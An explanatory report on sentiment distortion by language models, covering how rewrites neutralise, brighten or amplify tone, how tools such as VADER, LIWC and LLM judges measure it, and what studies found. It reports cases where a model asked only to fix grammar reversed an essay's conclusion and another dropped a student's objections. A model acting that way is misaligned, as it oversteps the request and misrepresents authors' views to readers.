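# How language models change the emotional tone of text

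## What it means for a language model to change the tone of a text

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that generates new text one piece at a time. People use these programs to polish letters, condense reviews and news reports, and draft messages from a short instruction. The output often differs in emotional tone from the original text, or from what a person would have written for the same purpose. Researchers have found such differences in essays, product reviews, news interviews and social media posts. Some found that the tone became more neutral, some that it became more positive, and some that emotional wording of every kind increased.

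Suppose a customer writes this to a shop:

> I ordered the lamp on 3 May. It arrived on 24 May with a cracked base. I have written to you twice and nobody has answered. I am fed up and I want my money back.

The customer pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a tidier version. One possible result (all of these are invented) is neutralised:

> The lamp I ordered on 3 May arrived on 24 May with a cracked base. I have written twice and have not yet had a reply. I would like a refund.

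Another is more positive:

> Thank you for the lamp, which arrived on 24 May. The base has a crack, and I have written to you about it. I am sure we can settle this with a refund.

And the complaint could also come back amplified:

> I ordered the lamp on 3 May and waited three miserable weeks, only to unpack a cracked base. I have written to you twice and you have ignored me completely. I am furious, and I demand my money back.

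### Sentiment, intensity, emotion and framing

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is. Researchers usually express it as a score or classify texts as positive, neutral or negative. In the survey *Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2020) uses the psychologists' term for sentiment, valence, alongside arousal, which ranges from calm to agitated. Arousal is close to what this report calls intensity, the strength of the feeling in a text. The original complaint and the amplified one are both negative, but the amplified one is much more intense. Intensity can also rise while sentiment stays the same, if a rewrite adds positive and negative words in equal measure.

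Emotions are the feelings a text expresses, such as anger, sadness or joy. "I am furious" and "I am heartbroken" might get the same sentiment score, but a shop manager would answer them differently. Tone is the text's overall emotional character, which combines its sentiment, intensity and emotions.

Tone depends on more than single words. Mohammad's example is "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off", which conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. A sentence can also describe something terrible without revealing the speaker's feelings, as when a newsreader reports that a war has created a refugee crisis. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether such a sentence counts as negative or neutral. The same problem arises with the neutralised complaint, which no longer expresses the customer's irritation but still reports a broken lamp. A scoring program may well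 rate it negative because of the word "cracked".

Framing is the selection and wording of facts so that one reading of them stands out. The definition goes back to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which describes it as a matter of selection and salience (how noticeable or memorable a piece of information is). Entman also held that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Every fact in the positive version of the complaint is true. The lamp arrived on 24 May, the base has a crack, and the customer did write. But this version leaves out the order date, and therefore the three-week wait, as well as the shop's failure to reply. A manager reading it would think that a contented customer was reporting a small, recent problem.

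Wording alone can have the same effect. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22% chose it. Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence its audience, because people bring their own beliefs to it. This caution applies to all the effects on readers discussed later in this report.

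Framing and sentiment overlap, and some researchers use sentiment to measure framing. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, sorted source texts and their machine-written summaries into the three sentiment classes and counted a framing change wherever the two classes differed. The framing-change rate was 21.86%. This measure is convenient but coarse. It would probably detect the positive version of the complaint. It would miss the amplified version, which is more negative than the original but in the same class, and a summary that dropped the three-week wait but kept the angry tone.

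### Which way the tone moves

One complaint is not enough to tell the directions apart. The neutralised version and the positive version both score higher than the original, so a researcher who looked only at complaints would see sentiment go up either way. A positive text has to be in the sample as well. Say the shop also receives a thank-you note, and say the scale runs from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). With invented scores, the pair might look like this:

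| | Complaint | Thank-you note | Average | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Neutralisation | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Positivity shift | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.35 | 1.1 |
| Amplification | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |

Neutralisation moves both positive and negative texts towards neutral, which narrows the spread of scores. A positivity shift is a rise in average sentiment, whatever happens to the spread. Amplification makes positive texts more positive and negative texts more negative. In this example, only the positivity shift changes the average. A change can also be both a neutralisation and a positivity shift. If the complaint had moved to 0 and the note to +0.4, the average would have risen and the gap would have shrunk.

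This makes some published results harder to interpret. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, the average sentiment of the texts fell from 13.18% to 11.39% when a Llama model "improved" them, and the study concludes that the model tends towards a more neutral tone. That may be right, but the originals were mildly positive on average, so the average would also have fallen if the model had made every text slightly more negative. Only the spread of the sentiment scores could show which happened. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had four models reply to and continue climate change discussions from Twitter and Reddit, and found that the models weakened negative emotions, often making them neutral or even positive. For negative posts alone, neutralisation and a shift towards positivity look much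 the same.

### Changed compared with what?

Researchers measure a change of tone against one of two reference points, which are easy to confuse. They can compare a model's output with the text it was given to rewrite or summarise, as Alessa and colleagues did, or with what people write for the same purpose. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with summaries written by humans and found that the models' summaries often had higher rates of framing.

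Comparing a model's text with its source can give a different answer from comparing it with what a person would write. If the customer had asked a level-headed friend to tidy the complaint, the friend would probably have taken out "I am fed up" too. The neutralised version would then differ clearly in tone from the source, but perhaps not from the friend's version. When a model drafts from scratch, there is no source text, so the draft can only be compared with human writing. Replies also need that comparison. Nobody expects a reply to an angry post to be equally angry, so we can't conclude much from a calm one until we know how calmly people reply.

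Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, made both comparisons on the same material. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had drafted an essay, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and counted emotional words in every version with a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with emotional labels. The students' own revisions typically changed any category of emotion by less than 5%. In the models' general revisions, positive words rose by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%.

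The two comparisons agree here because the students hardly changed the tone at all. A hired editor might have changed more, since people tend to leave their own sentences alone, and the essays cover only one topic and one genre. Still, the design rules out the explanation that any revision in response to those comments would have shifted the emotional language as much as the models did.

### When a change of tone is a distortion

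In this report, sentiment distortion means a systematic, unrequested difference in tone between a model's output and either the source text or comparable human writing. If a customer asks a chatbot to make an angry letter civil, the change in tone is not distortion, because the customer requested it.

Sometimes it is clear whether anyone asked for a change of tone. Abdulhai and colleagues asked a Claude Haiku model to correct only the grammar of a draft whose author had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the edited text, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The request to correct grammar did not cover this reversal. Requests such as "improve this" or "make it more professional" are less clear, because most people who make them want some change of tone and few could say how much. It can also be unclear whether a summary should keep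 the tone of its source. Alessa and colleagues assume that a change of framing affects the reader and should therefore be avoided, and that a summary of a news interview should be no more positive or negative than the interview. This seems right for news, but less obviously right for a shopper who wants only the practical points of a gushing review.

A change is systematic when it goes in the same direction across many texts. Random errors matter less over many texts because a complaint that comes out too harsh offsets one that comes out too mild, but systematic changes don't cancel out. In the essays on self-driving, the students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in all directions, while all three models made larger changes in a common direction.

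Distortion does the most damage when nobody notices it. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and some of them could use a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily said the result was less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written alone. So writers may sense a change and accept it. Readers are less able to detect one, because the shop manager who receives the cheerful version of the complaint never sees the original.

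### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* gives the example of "Anthropomorphism", which one recent model splits into four tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. When a setting called temperature is at its lowest, the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less probable ones. The tone of a text results from hundreds of these choices, such as whether "nobody", "still" or "would" comes after "I have written to you twice and".

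Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model so that it predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the goal as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a training text $x$ of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. In words: make the tokens that really came next as probable as possible, on average over all the text. The result is a base model. It can continue almost any text in almost any tone, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

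In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the base model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer a request instead of continuing it.

Preference training follows. In its standard form, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. Direct preference optimisation takes less computation because it skips the separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that tone is hard to specify as a single correct response, which makes it difficult to teach by example and natural to leave to raters' preferences. The tone raters prefer can therefore become the model's default.

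Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and reward the model for correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning of any kind cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Such training makes some of a model's existing tones more frequent and others rarer.

### How much text is AI-written or AI-edited

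About half of US adults say they use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, August 2026). The researchers mainly studied the web, running English-language pages from a public archive through an AI detector, a program that looks for statistical traces of machine writing. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was about 10% on .com sites during 2026 and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

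Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages published since then, the July figure was 35%. That figure may not represent all newer pages, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and, as the Pew Research Center acknowledges in its notes on method, those pages are not a random subset of the web.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the overall figure much higher, at about 24% of pages in August 2026, rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Their inclusion of all languages cannot explain the gap, since they found AI text to be more common on English pages than on others. The gap more likely arises because they corrected for detector error. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues estimated how many AI pages their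 detectors missed and how many human pages they wrongly flagged, and adjusted for both. They also excluded pages with very little text. The higher figure is probably more accurate for pages with more than a little text.

AI use varies across other kinds of writing. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025. Abdulhai and colleagues report that AI generated about 21% of the roughly 75,000 peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026, although the conference prohibited it. Researchers can't run detectors on private letters and emails, where a rewritten complaint would normally end up, so the best clue there is what people ask models to do. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations,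 in which about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied.

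## How tone and changes of tone are measured

The lamp example used made-up scores. To get real ones, researchers look the words up in a list, train a classifier on labelled texts, prompt a language model to rate the text, or have people rate it. These methods often give different scores for the same text, and all of them make errors that can look like a change of tone.

### Word lists

VADER is a free program that uses a lexicon to score the sentiment of social media posts. To build the lexicon, Hutto and Gilbert (2014, *VADER*) had ten people rate each of about 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept just over 7,500. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

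The program adds up the scores of the words it finds and adjusts them by five rules. Exclamation marks and capital letters make a score more extreme. Words such as "extremely" strengthen the next word, and words such as "marginally" weaken it. A negation among the three preceding words reverses the sign. Where the text contains "but", whatever comes before it counts half and whatever comes after it counts one and a half times. The exact amounts are in the code, where Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, add 0.733 for a word in capitals and 0.292 for each exclamation mark, up to four. VADER then squeezes the total, S, into the range from −1 to +1:

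$$\text{compound} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + 15}}$$

With the published word scores and rules, some short texts about the lamp come out like this:

| Text | S | Compound score |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is good. | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| The lamp is great. | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| The lamp is GREAT! | 4.1 | 0.73 |
| The lamp is not great. | −2.3 | −0.51 |
| The lamp is great, but the service is horrible. | −2.2 | −0.49 |
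| The lamp is great. The service is horrible. | 0.6 | 0.15 |

An editor who only tidied the capitals and the exclamation mark would lower the score from 0.73 to 0.62. The last two rows are more worrying because they contain the same facts in almost the same words, yet one scores as clearly negative and the other as mildly positive. A model that tends to break up long sentences could produce an apparent positivity shift just by replacing "but" with a full stop.

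Researchers must also choose the cutoffs that turn scores into classes. Hutto and Gilbert classed a text as positive at +0.05 or above and negative at −0.05 or below, while VADER's *About the Scoring* puts the cutoffs at +0.5 and −0.5. "The lamp is good" is positive under the first rule and neutral under the second, so a rewrite that replaced "great" with "good" would change the sentence's class only under the second.

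The formula also does not adjust for length. If the word scores in a short thank-you note add up to 3, its compound score is 3/√24, or 0.61. Four such notes pasted together have S = 12 and a score of 12/√159, or 0.95, although readers would not find them warmer than one. Longer negative texts move towards −1 in the same way. A model will therefore seem to amplify tone if it pads every text and to neutralise it if it writes short summaries.

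The score can also change too little when a long text is rewritten, because the curve is almost flat at the ends. At S = 24 the score is 0.99, and a rewrite that removed half the feeling from a very emotional essay might lower it only to 0.95. Researchers can avoid most of this by scoring each sentence and averaging the scores, although the average will fall if a model adds neutral sentences. VADER's *Python Code Example* scores one sentence at a time. Hutto and Gilbert tested the program on tweets and sentence-length snippets, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well it scores whole essays.

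The NRC Emotion Lexicon records which emotions people associate with a word. Mohammad, who created it with a colleague at the National Research Council Canada, says it marks about 14,000 English words yes or no for eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and for positive and negative sentiment. More than 2,000 people supplied the judgements, according to *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013). Researchers measure a text's tone by calculating the share of its words that carry each mark.

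That share measures vocabulary and can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of feeling. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment*, gives the example of "party", which people associate with joy although it doesn't mean joy. The list also merges a word's senses, lacks many specialist terms and contains a few errors. Mohammad advises researchers to report a 20% rise in the use of anger words, not in anger itself, and to draw no conclusions about single sentences. By that standard, the rise in positive and negative words that Abdulhai and colleagues found in model-revised essays shows a change in word choice. The essays may also have become more emotional to read, but counting words can't establish that on its own.

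LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial program that psychologists have used for decades, reports the percentage of a text's words that fall into each of its categories. The version that Hutto and Gilbert examined had 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion, all weighted equally, so "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" got the same score. LIWC's positive-emotion percentage therefore can't show that a rewrite has turned delight into mild approval. The current version also gives an "Emotional Tone" figure, which LIWC computes from several of its other measures, so it isn't a percentage of words.

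*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with survey answers from 1,208 US counties. Counties with higher LIWC positive-emotion scores reported lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). Much of this mismatch came from "lol", "love" and "good", which made up about a quarter of all the positive words counted. When the researchers removed those three words, the score's correlation with happiness changed from −0.13 to +0.13.

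Measuring a county's mood differs from measuring a letter's tone, and part of the error in the county measurements came from regional differences in how people use these words. But the dominance of a few common words also matters when measuring rewritten text. If a model habitually deletes "lol" or replaces "good" with a grander word, that habit alone can change LIWC's positive-emotion score across thousands of texts.

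### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from texts with known labels, such as reviews with star ratings, and then assigns a class or a score to new texts. It can learn from combinations of words, so it is better than a word list at scoring phrases whose tone doesn't come from any single word. In the county study, the trained models' scores all correlated with life satisfaction in the expected direction.

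Classifiers do worse on texts unlike the ones they learned from. In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier trained on general tweets from 2016 and 2017 to 801 Canadian tweets about COVID-19, to tell whether each tweet supported public health measures, opposed them or was neutral. By the researchers' estimates, the classifier found 40% of the supportive tweets and 43% of the opposed ones. It labeled 499 of the 801 tweets neutral. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model with no special training for the task, found 64% of the supportive and 63% of the opposed tweets.

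The classifier probably performed poorly in part because it measures how positive the wording is, while the researchers treated high scores as support and low scores as opposition. An angry tweet about people who won't wear masks, for example, has negative wording but supports masks. Studies of rewriting can also confuse tone with position, since a model can soften the wording of a complaint without changing its demand for a refund. A classifier that labels most texts neutral will also miss many changes in tone, because it will put both the complaint and its milder version in the neutral class.

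### Language models as judges

Researchers can also give a text to a language model and ask it for a class or a number. This requires no training data and works in many languages. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way to get their framing-change rate. They first tested the model on 500 Amazon reviews and report that its classes matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time.

An accuracy of 92% is good for a single label, but measuring a framing change takes two labels, one for the source and one for the summary. If no summary changed the tone and the judge's errors on the two texts were independent, it would label both correctly in 0.92 × 0.92 = 85% of cases. In nearly all of the other 15%, the labels would differ and the study would count a framing change. The study found a rate of 21.86% across reviews and news interviews combined.

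The real number of false alarms in reviews is probably lower. If the judge misclassifies a review, it may well make the same mistake on the summary, and some of the 8% will be reviews whose star ratings didn't match their words. The number for news interviews is unknown because the accuracy test covered only reviews. Errors also hide some real changes, so subtracting 15 points would be wrong. A better way to find the false-alarm rate is to give the judge pairs of texts that people agree have the same tone.

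Model judges can also give the same text different scores. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, asked GPT-4o 100 times to score one restaurant review from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Setting the temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness, didn't change the range, though the share of scores at 0.4 rose from 63% to 71%. A study that scored each text only once could mistake this variation for a change in an individual text's tone, but the random part averages out over many texts.

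Some contradictions occur within a single answer. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) had Google's Gemma 4 give Albanian news articles a sentiment class and a score, and in 8.53% of cases the two contradicted each other. A stricter prompt that stated the score limits for each class removed the contradictions, but the share of articles that got any sentiment label fell from 52% to 37%. The model's labels agreed with those of GDELT, a news database that scores tone automatically, for 59% of articles under the first prompt and 62% under the second. Neither set of labels is a gold standard, so we can't tell from their disagreement which one was wrong.

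A judge's rating may also depend on who the text is about. Hoxha and Qirici cite experiments by Elbouanani and colleagues in which the sentiment label of otherwise identical phrases changed when the researchers swapped the politicians' names. Anyone comparing the tone of texts about different people has to rule out this effect before attributing a difference to the model that wrote them.

### Human raters

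It seems natural to settle such questions by asking people, but people disagree too. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues had five crowdworkers label every tweet and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two raters agree on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For sentiment, kappa was 0.44. If the raters had used three classes equally often, chance agreement would be one in three, and this kappa would mean that two raters gave the same label to about 63% of tweets.

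Carelessness alone doesn't explain the raters' disagreement, since kappa was between 0.81 and 0.91 when the researchers asked crowdworkers what the tweets were about. Expertise may not help much. The researchers cite a study of COVID-19 tweets in which six expert raters reached only 0.33 to 0.62 on sentiment. Stance on health measures is not quite the same as tone, so 0.44 is a rough guide to how much people would agree about the tone of a rewritten letter.

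The wording of the question affects how much raters agree. Hutto and Gilbert asked raters to choose the score that "most other people" would choose, and the answers varied much less. Mohammad likewise got better agreement by asking how speakers of the language perceive a word than by asking what the word evoked in the rater. But minority readings disappear. Mohammad points out that a majority vote records only how most raters perceive a word, and that other groups may perceive it differently.

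This helps to explain why some programs seem to beat people. Hutto and Gilbert treated the average rating from 20 people as the correct score for each tweet. VADER's scores correlated with that average at 0.881, and a typical individual's at 0.888. When they sorted the tweets into three classes, VADER did better than individuals, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.96 against 0.84. Averaging 20 ratings smooths out individual moods and misreadings, and VADER's word scores are themselves averages of ten people's ratings. So the result shows that VADER predicts a group's judgement of a tweet better than one member of the group does, but not that it reads better than a person.

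Denis-Robichaud and colleagues estimated the error rates of all the raters and programs at once from their patterns of agreement, without treating anyone's labels as the truth. The statistical method they used comes from the evaluation of medical tests. By these estimates, GPT-4o-mini found more of the opposed tweets than most of the raters, whose rates were mostly between 54% and 61%. But it correctly left out only 84% of the tweets that were not opposed, compared with 94% or more for the raters.

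### Putting a number on the change

Once every text has a score, there are several ways to express how far a model has moved it. Let $x_i$ be the score of source text $i$, and $y_i$ the score of the model's version, for $n$ texts. The mean signed shift is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i)$$

A positive average change in sentiment score indicates a positivity shift. Neutralisation and amplification can leave the average unchanged, so researchers also need to measure the change in spread, usually by dividing the standard deviation of the scores for the model's versions by that for the source texts. A ratio below 1 suggests neutralisation, and a ratio above 1 suggests amplification.

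The framing-change rate uses classes instead of scores. Alessa and colleagues define it as

$$\varphi = \frac{k}{n}$$

where $k$ is the number of summaries, out of $n$, whose class differs from that of the source. The rate shows how often the class changed but not in which direction. A table of class transitions supplies the direction. Take two invented models, each of which rewrites the same 100 texts:

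| Change of class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10 | 10 |
| Positive to neutral | 10 | 0 |
| Neutral to positive | 0 | 10 |
| Framing-change rate | 20% | 20% |

Models A and B have the same framing-change rate, but A neutralises texts and B shifts them towards the positive. A table of these transitions should also give the number of source texts in each class. If 70 of the 100 texts were positive and 12 were negative, model A neutralised 10 of the 70 positive texts (14%) and 10 of the 12 negative ones (83%). Alessa and colleagues report each transition as a share of all summaries, so readers need to know the mix of source texts before concluding that a model plays down praise more than criticism.

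Percentage changes make sense only when zero means "none", as it does for the number of angry words. On a sentiment scale, zero is a point in the middle, so percentages can mislead. A rise in average sentiment from 0.01 to 0.11 is an increase of 1,000%, while the same rise from 0.51 to 0.61 is an increase of about 20%. The same rise from −0.01 to 0.09 comes out as −1,000%, even though the text became more positive. Mohammad also warns that in some lexicons even the midpoint does not separate positive words from negative ones.

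### Regression to the mean

If a researcher picks out the angriest and the most delighted letters in a shop's files and has a model rewrite them, the scores of both groups will probably move towards the middle even if the model preserves the tone perfectly. This movement can look like neutralisation.

Every score contains some error. An instrument may rate a complaint as harsher than it reads because the customer used a word with a very low score. Letters with errors like this are more likely to end up among the most extreme, so the errors in the extreme groups mostly exaggerate the tone. When a model rewords the letters, the instrument makes new errors, which are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and the scores of both extreme groups move back towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

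How far they fall back depends on the instrument's reliability, $r$, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the texts. If the errors in the two scores are independent, a text with score $x$, in a sample with average $\mu$, has an expected score after a faithful rewrite of

$$E[y \mid x] = \mu + r(x - \mu)$$

With a reliability of 0.8, a text that scored 0.60 away from the average should score 0.48 away after a rewrite, even though its tone has not changed. This shift toward the average is smaller if the rewrite keeps most of the original words, because many of the same measurement errors then recur.

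The spread of scores across the whole sample is safer evidence of neutralisation. Measurement errors move some middling scores outwards as the extreme ones move inwards, so the standard deviation stays the same if the instrument is equally reliable on both sets of texts. A clear narrowing therefore suggests real neutralisation, provided the sample includes middling texts as well as extreme ones.

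A narrower spread of scores among the rewrites still doesn't prove that the model muted the tone. A model's tidy prose may be easier to score than customers' letters, and smaller scoring errors would narrow the spread even if the tone stayed the same. At a reliability of 0.8, removing the error completely would cut the standard deviation by 11%, since √0.8 is 0.89. Under VADER, shorter texts would also narrow the spread. The researcher can also reverse the comparison by picking the most extreme rewrites and looking up their sources. If regression to the mean is the only effect, those sources will be milder than the rewrites, and the model will seem to have amplified the tone.

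### Controls

Human rewrites are the most useful control. If people revise the same texts under the same instructions, and the researcher scores both sets of revisions with the same instrument, regression to the mean should affect both in much the same way, so most of the difference in scores reflects a difference between the model and the people. Abdulhai and colleagues had such a control, the students' own revisions, though revisions by strangers would be a stricter one. The human versions should also be about as long as the model's, or the researcher should score both sentence by sentence.

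A second measure of tone is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first. LIWC and the NRC lexicon both count words, so a model's tendency to use certain words can skew both in the same direction, and their agreement adds little evidence. Combining a word list with human ratings works better. For example, replacing "but" with a full stop changes VADER's score a lot but would hardly change a human reader's rating. Raters should see the texts in random order without knowing which is the source, and a model judge should score each text several times.

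Either way, researchers need to test the instrument on the kind of text they are studying, including the model's own output. Mohammad recommends checking the most frequent emotion words in the data and deleting entries that don't fit. For the lamp shop, that might mean deleting "cracked" if the aim is to measure the customer's irritation, since any accurate version of the complaint has to mention the crack.

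## Rewriting and polishing a person's text

Experiments comparing people's writing with a language model's polished version have found two kinds of change in emotional tone. In some, models made social media posts and product reviews more neutral. In others, models increased the number of both positive and negative words in student essays. A single rewrite can do both, because adding positive and negative words can bring the balance between them closer to zero.

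### Tweets and product reviews

Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School ran the largest of these experiments, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025 as *Echoes of authenticity*. They had a language model paraphrase 50,000 tweets about climate change, keeping each within Twitter's character limit. *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026) dates the tweets to 2019 to 2021, before chatbots became everyday writing tools. A Warwick Business School statement on an early version of the paper names GPT-4 as the model and VADER as the scoring program.

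The model neutralised the tweets' tone, making positive tweets less positive and negative tweets less negative, which reduced the variation in scores. Negative tweets moved further towards neutral than positive ones did, so the average score rose slightly. Neither Maddox nor the school's statement quantifies these shifts, so their direction is clearer than their size.

The narrower spread of scores is the most convincing part of the result, because regression to the mean would not produce it. The character limit also kept the model from padding the tweets, and padding would have made VADER's scores more extreme.

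VADER's rules for emphasis probably explain some of the effect. Rewriting an emphatic tweet with ordinary capitals and punctuation makes its score milder, even if the words stay the same. Readers would also notice the missing emphasis, so the change in tone is real, but a human copy-editor might well have made it too. Wang and colleagues compared the paraphrases with the original tweets, not with human paraphrases, so their results don't show how much people would have changed the tone.

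The team then repeated the test on thousands of product reviews, which ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* identifies as Amazon reviews. Praise and criticism both became milder again, so the effect is not limited to Twitter or to arguments about the climate. But people often write both reviews and tweets because they feel strongly about something. Wang and colleagues also showed that paraphrased tweets can change the results of public opinion research, and they tested ways to correct for this.

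### Why average sentiment can rise or fall

Neutralisation can raise or lower the average sentiment score, depending on the mix of texts. Suppose a model takes 0.1 off the score of every positive text and adds 0.2 to the score of every negative one. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average rises by 0.05. If 80% of the texts are positive, the same changes lower the average by 0.04.

This may be why average sentiment rose slightly in the Warwick experiment but fell in *CLEAR*, where models "improved" arguments. The English texts in *CLEAR*, which included two collections of student essays, started out mildly positive, with averages between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the models lowered those averages. A set of short German arguments started out more negative than positive. On average, a classifier gave them a 77% probability of being neutral, 19% of being negative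 and 4% of being positive, and the models made them much more positive.

So in both languages the tone moved away from its original lean, as one would expect from neutralisation. The comparison is rough because the study scored German and English texts differently. The German texts may also have moved past neutral to the opposite tone.

*CLEAR* also reports how many individual texts a Llama 3.1 model shifted in each direction. The researchers counted a negative shift when the score fell by more than 20% of its original size and a positive shift when it rose by more than 20%. They give these results:

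| Shift | Printed count | Printed share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 335 | 46.16% |
| Neither | 203 | 26.40% |
| Positive | 211 | 27.44% |

The count of 335 in the first row is almost certainly a misprint for 355, and the percentages are right. The counts and percentages in the other two rows imply a total of 769 texts, and 46.16% of 769 is 355.

A bigger problem is the average percentage change, which was +628.55% even though the median was −14.59% and average sentiment fell. Percentage changes mean little when the original score is close to zero, and one essay's original score was almost exactly zero. The researchers infer from this average that positive shifts were rare but strong. That inference is doubtful, because a few original scores near zero could produce the same figure.

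### Student essays gain emotional words

The texts in *CLEAR* included the essays on self-driving cars that Abdulhai and colleagues gave to three other models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model). Those models used more emotional vocabulary than the original essays. Positive words rose by 37–54%, negative words by 24–38%, and words that people associate with trust by 17–53%. Abdulhai and colleagues write in their introduction that the models roughly doubled both positive and negative language, but the increases they measured were much smaller.

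In one example, a student's opening paragraph mentioned the death of a woman in Arizona, listed arguments for self-driving cars and four against, and concluded in favour of them. GPT-5 mini cut the paragraph from about 140 words to 90. It replaced all four objections with a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. It also added that the cars could save lives, and referred to the woman's death as a "fatal Arizona collision".

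The revised paragraph is both more favourable and more compact, and compactness alone can raise the share of emotional words. In general revisions, the models used 40–60% fewer pronouns, 25–50% fewer determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and 57–90% more adjectives. If an editor deletes nine words such as "I", "my" and "the" from a 100-word passage with 8 emotional words, the share of emotional words rises from 8% to 8.8%, a relative increase of 10%.

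That effect is too small to account for all of a 37–54% rise, but it could account for some of it. It would also raise positive and negative words together, which fits the pattern in the essays. The loss of pronouns may also make an essay feel less emotional to a reader. For example, "The delay was frustrating" has an emotional word but no mention of who is frustrated, unlike "I am fed up".

### How a text can gain emotional words and become more neutral

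Researchers can disagree about whether a model's rewrite made a text more emotional or more neutral, depending on how they measure emotion. Suppose a complaint has 2 positive and 6 negative words per 100, and the model's rewrite has 4 positive and 7 negative. The text is more emotional by the number of emotional words, which rises from 8 to 11. But it is more neutral by net sentiment, the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, which moves from −4 to −3.

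A model might rewrite the lamp complaint like this (the text is invented): "I was disappointed that the lamp arrived damaged and that my messages went unanswered. I would appreciate a refund, and I trust that you can resolve the problem promptly." The rewrite replaces the customer's "fed up" with several milder negative words and polite positive ones that the customer never used.

A model can also weaken praise by adding a reservation to a thank-you note. The table below gives invented counts per 100 words for a complaint and a thank-you note of equal length, after two rewrites. The balancing rewrite adds mostly words that oppose the text's original tone, and the amplifying rewrite adds only words that reinforce it.

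| | Complaint: positive / negative | Net | Note: positive / negative | Net | Both texts: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 2 / 6 | −4 | 6 / 2 | +4 | 8 / 8 |
| Balancing rewrite | 4 / 7 | −3 | 7 / 4 | +3 | 11 / 11 |
| Amplifying rewrite | 2 / 9 | −7 | 9 / 2 | +7 | 11 / 11 |

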